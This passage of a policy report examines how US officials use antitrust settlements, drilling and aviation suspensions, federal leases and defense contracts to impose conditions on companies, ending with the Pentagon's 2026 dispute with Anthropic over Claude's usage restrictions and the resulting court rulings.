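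The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes how HPE hired three well-connected advisers, one of whom had helped recommend candidates for senior jobs in the Justice Department. In April, along with its proposed settlement, HPE offered an "Invest in America" plan that included $70 billion of investment over five years, a larger factory in Wisconsin and $50 million for university engineering programs. It later offered to make its commitments on jobs, visas and education legally binding.

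The department's Antitrust Division rejected HPE's proposals and asked the company to sell Juniper's wireless business. The division's head, Gail Slater, objected strongly to including the investment plan. Her deputy, Roger Alford, later testified that, by her account, one of HPE's lobbyists had threatened to "destroy" her if she did not approve the settlement. HPE then appealed to more senior officials, who settled over the division's objections. The company also sent them a draft of the government's public explanation of the settlement.

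HPE agreed to sell Instant On, which mostly served smaller customers and had about 0.1 percent of the market in question. It also agreed to license the source code of Juniper's AI software for managing wireless networks to a competitor. In the last exchange of drafts, the department removed the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices for a year. It fired Alford and another deputy a month later for "insubordination", and Slater resigned in February 2026.

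HPE had a case on the merits, and the government might well have lost at trial. HPE said the merger would help it compete with Cisco and would serve national security, and intelligence officials supported the merger. The merged company would have about 27 percent of the market, below the 30 percent at which courts usually presume that a merger is illegal.

Attorneys general from 12 states and the District of Columbia joined the case and spent almost three months obtaining documents and testimony. They showed that HPE had failed to disclose meetings with officials of the CIA and the Pentagon, among others. The government had told the public that a full trial was the only alternative it had considered. Judge Casey Pitts ruled that both HPE and the government had broken the Tunney Act's disclosure rules, but he approved the settlement on August 12, 2026.

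Pitts accepted that blocking the merger would protect competition better than the settlement. But he had no power to block it, and if he rejected the settlement, the department could drop the lawsuit and leave the public with nothing. He also ruled that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it. By that reasoning, almost any concession is better than none, so the department can make a weak settlement acceptable by being willing to abandon the case.

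The Tunney Act still has some effect, though legal experts asked whether it was now a dead letter, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). The act let the states bring the investment offer and the lobbying to light, and HPE had to state to the court that there was no side deal. The department may also have dropped the plan partly because it knew a judge would see the settlement, though nobody has established why. States can still sue on their own. Twelve of them sued over Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros., and a judge approved their settlement in September 2026, as ABC News' *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (2026) reports.

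### What antitrust officials have asked of AI companies

HPE's licence gives a competitor access to AI software that finds the causes of faults in a wireless network. The terms are meant to preserve competition, so they let the buyer hire up to 30 Juniper engineers and let a trustee run the sale if HPE does not complete it in time. They do not require anyone to test the software for dangers.

The largest antitrust case to affect AI developers is the one against Google over internet search. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

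In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale of Chrome. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its browser or its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. These may include AI companies, because he thought chatbots were becoming rivals to search engines. The order includes protections for users' privacy and the security of the shared data, but does not address what Google's or a competitor's model might do. A technical committee helps enforce it. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

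Officials have obtained even less from the partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The study covered access to computing power, the cost of switching partners and the sharing of sensitive business information, but it imposed no terms.

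Technology companies have also acquired AI talent and technology without an ordinary merger. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. In December, Nvidia agreed to license the technology of the chip designer Groq and hire its leaders, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Officials can investigate such deals, but they have less leverage when the companies do not need clearance for a full takeover.

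None of the terms in these cases concerned model safety, partly because safety conditions have little connection to antitrust law. Pitts called the effects of HPE's investment plan "irrelevant" because the plan had no connection to the market in question, and a judge might say the same of a promise to test models. State attorneys general did obtain safety terms in OpenAI's restructuring, but through their power over charities.

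A foreign purchase of an AI developer would give federal officials a better opportunity to impose safety terms. CFIUS reviews deals for risks to national security, so it could reasonably require a buyer to protect model weights or keep certain staff away from them, much as it vetted Sprint's equipment. It could also fine a company that broke these terms. But most of CFIUS's work is confidential by law, so the public might learn of a safety term only if the company broke it.

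## Permits, certificates and suspensions in energy and aviation, and data-center sites

Companies that want to merge ask officials for a new approval, while oil companies and aircraft makers already operate under permission that the government can withdraw after an accident and restore once the company has fixed the fault. Officials then rarely have to argue about whether the hazard is real, because people have just died or narrowly escaped.

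### The drilling moratorium after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 people, and about 5 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. The Interior Department, which leases the seabed to oil companies, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Daly (2010), in *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf*, counted 33 operations that had to stop. The suspension also applied to companies that had no part in the accident.

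Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted the deepwater drilling moratorium on October 12, about seven weeks early, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). The Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* required any company that wanted to drill to have written, enforceable commitments that equipment to contain a blowout would be available promptly. The company's chief executive also had to certify that it had complied with every regulation. Inspectors planned to check each deepwater operation before drilling resumed, including the tests of its blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should seal a well in an emergency.

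Some of those regulations were new. Twelve days earlier, the department had announced a rule on well design, drilling fluids and blowout preventers, and another requiring every operator to run a safety and environmental management system, a formal program for finding and controlling hazards. The rules covered the whole industry and stayed in force after the moratorium ended. The major oil companies also committed $1 billion to a system for containing blowouts. They might have done so anyway, since another uncontrolled spill could have closed the Gulf to all of them.

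Peter Lehner, executive director of the environmental group NRDC, argued in the group's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) that Salazar should have kept the ban until investigators knew what had caused the blowout. Lehner had a point, since Salazar's own memo referred to "suspected root causes". But the moratorium was putting people along the coast out of work, and Salazar expected to write further rules as investigators reported their findings.

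The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) reviewed these reforms and found improvement. The government had created a regulator concerned only with offshore safety. Companies had spent billions of dollars on equipment to cap a runaway well, where none had existed before, and had updated more than 250 safety standards. The expert committee lacked the data to measure the trend, but judged that most of the industry was approaching the middle of a five-step scale for how well companies manage the risk of catastrophe.

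It also found gaps. Contractors do at least 80 percent of the work offshore, but the regulator can enforce the management-system rule only against the companies that hold the leases. Poor coordination between BP and its contractors had contributed to the blowout, and the committee was still concerned about this weakness 13 years later. When an audit finds a fault, the operator has to submit a plan to correct it but doesn't have to look for the root cause. The industry never made a collective commitment to safety like that of reactor owners, who agreed to inspect one another, and companies producing about a third of offshore oil and gas had not joined its own safety center.

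### BP's suspension from government contracts

On November 28, 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP and its main affiliates from new federal contracts. Two weeks earlier, prosecutors had charged a BP company over the 11 Deepwater Horizon deaths and with obstructing Congress. The company pleaded guilty. PBS reported that the suspension kept BP from leasing more offshore oil and gas properties and from renewing its fuel contracts with the US military.

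BP sued the EPA in August 2013. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and other groups asked the court to declare the EPA's action unlawful and called it unprecedented, according to the Chamber's case summary, *BP Exploration & Production Inc., et al. v. Gina McCarthy, EPA Administrator*. In November the EPA increased the pressure on BP by proposing a fixed-term debarment.

The two sides settled on March 13, 2014, before a court ruled. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA lifts ban on BP winning federal contracts* (2014) reported that the government was due to auction drilling leases on millions of acres in the Gulf the following week, which must have made BP more eager to settle. Environmental groups condemned the deal and pointed out that the cleanup was unfinished.

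Under the EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), BP accepted five years of conditions on safety, ethics and management. A board had to review its contracts for deepwater rigs and for cementing, the work that seals a well. BP had to audit new drilling and cementing contractors before using them, and give the EPA the results of its offshore safety audits within 30 days. It also had to track leaks, injuries and overdue repairs and report them to directors and the offshore safety regulator. If BP did not fix faults found in the audits, the EPA could treat this as a breach.

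An independent auditor reported on BP's compliance each year. BP proposed at least two candidates, the EPA decided which were acceptable, and BP chose one and paid for the work. The auditor had to be free of any conflict of interest arising from a business relationship with BP in the previous five years. But the agreement assumed that the auditor could usually work from BP's own reports and certificates and those of two monitors put in place by the criminal case, and could ask for more records if these weren't enough.

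BP (2016) lists the seven deficiencies the auditor found for 2014. BP had submitted an internal audit late, left a topic out of its ethics training, told employees in Puerto Rico about the agreement too late, and appointed four senior people without first checking that the government had not excluded them. The other three deficiencies concerned how and when the head of ethics reported to directors and executives. None of the seven concerned drilling. BP may have been carrying out its drilling duties well, but an auditor who works mainly from documents would find mostly paperwork faults either way.

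One of the two monitors, who examined the safety of BP's drilling, demanded much more, making 113 recommendations in July 2015. BP objected that the proposals might exceed the court's order, conflict with regulations or be unwise. After months of talks and a Justice Department ruling on 20 disputed items, BP adopted 93 alternative recommendations. The parties merged or dropped 18 of the originals and postponed two until the regulator had written new rules. These counts do not measure how much the bargaining weakened the monitor's advice. The monitor's authority came from the guilty plea, and the EPA's agreement reinforced it by making it a breach for BP to refuse to adopt or fund his final recommendations.

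BP took the threat of another suspension seriously. An internal BP risk paper noted that a high-quality annual report could make minor lapses less likely to lead to one. According to another internal paper, BP had completed more than 3,250 milestones by February 2019, and the auditor's final report found no deficiencies. The agreement expired the next month.

### Boeing's production cap

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, which Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) called unprecedented. The cap suited the hazard because a rushed factory makes more mistakes, and it gave Boeing a financial reason to fix its production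 lines.

The cap probably had little effect on Boeing at first. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that output in 2024 fell well below the limit because Boeing was dealing with investigations and a strike that stopped its factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing did not reach 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025, and from then on the cap limited its production.

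In 2024 the FAA told Boeing to write a plan for improving quality, and it tracked the company's progress with six measures, including hours spent redoing faulty work and shortages of parts from suppliers. Before the FAA would raise its cap on production, inspectors based at the factory had to review whether Boeing could safely build more aircraft.

The FAA loosened its control over Boeing in steps. Since two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, it had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates every other week, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. On October 17 it raised the production cap to 42 aircraft a month, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the manufacturing lines. Boeing credited its safety management system, according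 to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025), and the FAA said it would not change how it oversaw the company.

The FAA's reason for letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again was sound, provided the change does put more inspectors on the production lines. Inspectors who watch the work as it happens have a better chance of catching a mistake like the missing bolts on a 737 MAX that Boeing had recently delivered. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate when that aircraft left the factory, and its final check did not stop the delivery.

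### Getting permission back

In all three cases, officials withheld something connected to the danger, set conditions for returning it, and had someone outside the company check the results. Each company could therefore end its losses by making repairs.

The connection between the penalty and the safety problem was loosest for BP. Suspension exists to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, so it was reasonable to make BP drill more safely before it could lease more of the Gulf. The link between well safety and selling fuel to the military is harder to see, except that losing the sales hurt BP. The EPA could answer that a company convicted of lying to Congress is a risk to any buyer.

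The FAA had its own inspectors inside Boeing's factories, while BP's auditor relied largely on what BP and the monitors had written. Both outside checks measured effort better than safety. Disasters like Deepwater Horizon are so rare that a careless company can go years without one, so officials counted completed milestones or hours of rework and had to assume that these made an accident less likely.

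Officials also acted late. The EPA had disqualified BP companies twice before, in 2008 after a conviction over oil spills in Alaska and in 2009 after a conviction over an explosion that killed 15 workers at a Texas refinery. Each notice covered the company responsible and named the facility where the violation had happened, but neither covered the BP company that was drilling in the Gulf. A wider review of BP's management in 2009 might have found the same weaknesses in the Gulf company, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the blowout.

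An official who restricts an AI model before it has caused serious harm has the advantage of acting early, but doesn't have an accident investigation to show what needs fixing. This makes it harder to write a clear condition for lifting the restriction, and also gives the company more reason to want a clear condition.

### Empire Wind and the gas pipelines

In April 2025, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum stopped work on Empire Wind, a 54-turbine wind farm off Long Island that the Norwegian energy company Equinor is building at a cost of at least $5 billion. E&E News' *Equinor says Trump has allowed Empire Wind to resume construction* reports that Equinor had obtained its lease in 2017 and its final permit in 2024, and was preparing to install the foundations when the order came. The project had not had an accident, but Burgum said that the government had not studied its potential effects enough.

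The department let work resume about a month later. Bloomberg's *Trump Reverses NY Wind Farm Stance in Pipeline Deal With Hochul* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that President Trump had reached a deal with New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, that could allow new gas pipelines in the state. The two had spoken at least three times over the preceding weekend. Audacy's *Trump U-turns on NY wind farm in pipeline deal with Hochul* traces the deal to a meeting in March, a month before the stop-work order, where they discussed the Constitution Pipeline, which would have carried gas from Pennsylvania into New York. According to City Limits, the state refused the project permits in 2016 and its developer dropped it in 2020.

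New York denied the reported deal. A state spokesman told Inside Climate News that "No agreement was reached for a new gas pipeline" (*Trump Reverses Course on Empire Wind, Lifting Pause*). Hochul said she had fought for some 1,500 union jobs and that the state would work with the administration on new energy projects that complied with state law. Equinor credited the lifting of the stop-work order to talks with regulators and federal, state and city officials (JPT, *US lifts stop work order for Empire Wind project*).

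The federal account was more consistent with a deal. The agency that had issued the order told Newsday only that it had lifted the order "during the ongoing review" of the project's environmental effects. The White House referred the newspaper to a post in which Burgum welcomed Hochul's apparent openness to new gas pipelines but did not mention the wind farm. In E&E News' *Trump spared a New York wind project*, Steve Milloy, an anti-wind activist, complained that a New York pipeline was nowhere near completion and asked to hear any remaining terms of the deal.

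Nobody has published a written agreement, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. But Burgum's post is good evidence that the administration wanted pipelines and linked them to its decision. The department let construction go ahead before finishing the review, which suggests the environmental concern was not serious. Neither the department nor Equinor announced any change that would reduce the project's effects on the sea.

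The administration had a legitimate interest in pipelines. Burgum argued that more gas would lower energy bills in New York and New England, and presidents and governors often bargain over energy policy. The problem is that the pressure fell on Equinor, which was losing money over a dispute it could not settle because it had no power over New York's pipeline permits. New York's decisions come under suspicion too, because the state is supposed to judge a pipeline on its merits, not approve it in return for a wind farm.

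In November 2025 New York approved a different gas pipeline, the Northeast Supply Enhancement, which it had previously rejected. The state may have had other reasons, such as worries about the supply of gas. In December the Interior Department halted Empire Wind again, along with four other offshore wind farms, this time citing national security. Any concession the state made for the wind farm in May therefore protected it for only seven months. A federal judge let Equinor resume work in January 2026.

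### Safety terms for data centers on federal land

The government can also attach safety terms to a permission before granting it. President Biden tried this with AI six days before he left office. His Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their land where companies could build data centers for frontier models. Companies would compete for the leases, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

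Two of the lease terms dealt with the models. Companies would have to follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security to protect everything at the site, including model weights. They would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to cooperate in research and testing. The testing would check any model that a company developed, changed, ran or stored there for national security risks and other significant dangers.

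The order stopped well short of licensing. It set no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model, and the testing agreement was meant only to "facilitate" evaluations. A developer that disliked the terms could build on private land. The security term was more specific, because a tenant that did not follow a published standard would break its lease. Together, the two terms would still have given the government access to new models and an enforceable way to protect their weights, which it had failed to get from the White House commitments of 2023.

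Companies would also have had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power, pay the full cost of grid connections, and report who was investing in the site. They would have had to plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms, buy American-made chips where practicable or help a supplier to qualify, and give the government access to their models for national security work at market rates or better. The selection criteria favored companies that paid prevailing wages and hired apprentices.

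Some of these terms served public purposes unrelated to AI safety, and critics could call them favours to the clean-energy industry and labor unions. However, Biden published them in advance, and they applied to every applicant. The government may also set more conditions as a landlord than as a regulator, because nobody is entitled to use its land. But each extra term made the sites less attractive, which risked reducing the number of developers who would accept the whole package, including the safety terms.

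President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, months before construction was due to begin, so the question was never answered. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to speed up data center construction by offering large projects loans, grants and tax incentives, shortening their environmental reviews and opening more federal land to them. It does not require model testing or protection of model weights. Land on military bases comes with a security condition meant to protect the base.

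The administration argued that the country needed data centers quickly for its prosperity and security, and that federal rules were slowing them down. Many AI developers would agree. But the testing term applied to models, and a company could have built its data center while its staff and the institute's were still arranging the tests. Trump could have kept that term and dropped the clean-power rules, which were much more likely to cause delay.

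### What states and counties have asked for

In 2026 states and counties began to use their own permits as leverage over data centers. On July 14 New York Governor Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on very large ones. According to Randolph's *Why New York State imposed a data center moratorium* (2026), it can last up to a year and covers sites that can draw at least 50 megawatts, except those whose applications for certain permits the state had already accepted as complete. For comparison, 80,000 American homes use about 100 megawatts of electricity, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

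Like the 2010 drilling moratorium, New York's pause covers a whole class of projects, has a time limit, and gives officials a chance to write rules before work resumes. The main difference is that New York acted before the data centers were built, so companies have less money at risk in the state and can more easily go elsewhere.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers, though governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a moratorium in practice. In October, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year ban in that state.

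So far these pauses have mostly given local officials time. They have said they will use it to study the industry and write guidelines, according to Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*. In May, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, published recommendations that include watching for applications that hide a data center behind a vague description such as "light industrial".

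The demands likely to follow concern electricity bills, water and the surrounding area. Hochul said New York's rules would protect "ratepayers, the environment, the energy grid and communities". She did not list jobs or the safety of the models that companies train or run in data centers. South Dakota's researchers also focused on electricity, water, household bills and effects on local communities.

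State and local officials have good reasons to stick to these subjects. Laws on land use, water and power give them authority over a building's effects on the people around it. A county that required a company to test its models before building a data center would probably lose in court, and would have nobody qualified to interpret the results. The company applying for the permit may not develop the models. The South Dakota memo notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's largest data centers, and three of the four rent computing power to other businesses. A developer could also train a model in another state and still sell it to people in New York.

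A site permit could more reasonably cover physical security than any other part of model safety. A thief who got into a data center might steal model weights, and building owners and local authorities routinely discuss fences, guards and access controls. But a county would need federal help to know what protection is enough against foreign spies.

The federal government does not face the same limits when it leases its own land. Trump's order still tells the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make sites available, so a president could restore the testing and security terms without Congress. The next president could revoke that order just as quickly, but a company that had already signed a lease would have to obey its terms unless the government agreed to change them.

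## Government contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government can influence far more companies by buying from them than by leasing property to them. A supplier that rejects a buyer's terms normally loses only the sale. But in 2026, after Anthropic refused a contract term, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a national security risk and excluded it from the military's supply chain.

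### How a customer makes rules

Government contracts can work like regulation because the government buys the goods, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may sell. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), by a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, describes three ways an official preference becomes a requirement.

The government uses its purchasing power most openly when Congress sets the terms in law. For example, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to build separate versions for the government, so the rule also changed what private customers bought.

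A president can also issue an executive order, which the White House budget office turns into guidance and agencies turn into contract clauses. The least visible route needs no order or rule. An agency can score bidders higher for following a practice it favors, or a large contractor can require the practice of its suppliers because it expects the agency to care.

Some contract criteria are pass or fail, so a company that does not meet them cannot win the contract. Others only earn a bidder extra marks. Tillipman thinks extra marks are often more powerful at first, because companies change their behavior before officials announce a mandate. Officials can later make the same criteria pass or fail.

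The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, known as CMMC, shows how long it can take to impose a requirement through contracts. In 2010 a presidential order set up a common system for handling sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon later required contractors to protect such information, but for years it mostly took their word that they did. Under CMMC, a company must reach the security level named in a contract to win the work. Companies assess themselves at the lowest level, while many of those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an outside assessor. The Pentagon began putting the requirement into contracts in November 2025, after industry lobbying had narrowed the program and slowed it for years. The rule is a suitable use of contracting power because companies that make parts for weapons are an obvious target for foreign spies.

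Requirements like this also reach companies that never deal with the government. A contractor that certifies compliance can face a fraud suit if a supplier's failure makes the certification false, so it writes the same terms into its subcontracts. An AI developer may therefore have to follow federal rules because a customer built its model into a product for an agency. Tillipman warns that the voluntary review of frontier models under the June 2026 executive order could become a condition of federal business in the same way.

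### The "woke AI" clauses

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The budget office then issued guidance on "Unbiased AI Principles". According to Tillipman, the Energy Department applied them by requiring its contracting officers to insert an AI clause that binds subcontractors at every tier, and a company that breaks it may lose the contract. The department also calls compliance "material" to whether a company gets paid, which matters because the government can sue for triple damages over a false claim only if the falsehood was material.

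A buyer can reasonably want accurate answers, and safety researchers also want models to be truthful. Neutrality is much harder to test than accuracy. A company can't be sure which answers an official will consider biased, and it could lose a great deal by guessing wrong.

Officials may also object to a developer's safety measures. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would bar AI systems from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Many of the refusals that developers train into their models are discretionary in this sense, because no law requires them.

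In June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to defense and intelligence agencies. Tillipman reports that it requires them to end contracts, "where lawful," with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its AI policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. This standard gives officials more room to punish a supplier they dislike than an ordinary contract dispute, which is about whether a company broke a particular term. The words "where lawful" leave older protections for contractors in place. By the time Trump signed the memorandum, the Pentagon and Anthropic had already spent months fighting over what a supplier may refuse.

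### Anthropic's two restrictions

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The government gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Tillipman identifies the agreement as an "other transaction", a flexible deal outside the standard purchasing rules, so the two sides have only the protections they negotiate. Claude also reached classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir.

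*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. Anthropic had looser rules for the military than for the public, and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a person's decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits.

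In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

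In a January 9, 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military uses. Tillipman interprets this instruction as covering safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms. Hegseth wrote in the memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

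### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and bar it from those systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

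Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defense.

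Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Civilian agencies had already begun to cut off access. The Treasury and State departments dropped Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

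The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the designation and the wider restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the risk of working with it. As in the hypothetical examples earlier in this report, the threat was powerful because the company stood to lose much more than the contract in dispute.

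Anthropic refused anyway, which would be surprising if it cared only about money. It said that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. It may also have expected to win in court. The refusal brought some commercial benefit too, because a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. It accepted "any lawful use" and described limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by reference to law and Pentagon policy "as they exist today". After a public backlash and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on March 2. The new text forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also affirmed that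 its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

Tillipman found several weaknesses in these terms. The government decides for itself what the law allows, at least when it acts. The word "intentionally" may leave out information about Americans that the system gathers as a by-product of another task. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI would probably have to dispute the breach afterwards or withdraw its technology. OpenAI has not published the whole agreement or explained what type of contract it is, so outsiders can't tell what remedies it has.

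Technical safeguards may be the better protection. OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own classifiers and involve staff with security clearances, so it could block a forbidden use as it happened. Tillipman points out that nobody knows whether these safeguards or the "any lawful use" term would prevail if they conflicted. Altman told employees he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

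Tillipman thinks officials preferred OpenAI's terms because they leave the government to interpret the limits and remove the risk that a vendor will shut off its model during an operation. But OpenAI appears to have kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems. The OpenAI agreement would have been an odd solution if the Pentagon's main worry had been a supplier's ability to interfere.

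### The California ruling

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge his use of the first, section 3252, passed in 2010, in a federal district court. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review action under the second, passed in 2018. Lawfare noted that no court had interpreted either statute and that no domestic company was known to have received such a designation.

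Anthropic sued in California on March 9. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for the company on almost every claim on August 27.

In an order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In a retaliation case, a company must show that the law protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then has to prove it would have done the same thing anyway. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only written analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

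The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials cleared and praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also relied on a government filing, which she took as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved Anthropic.

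The statute defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before deploying it. By August the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim about access and were relying on a loss of trust instead.

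Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

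The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person", whether or not an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. An agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In urgent cases the agency can act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

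In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, 2026, the court rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

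The main question was whether the statute requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On his reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

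On that reading, the facts favored the Pentagon. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19.

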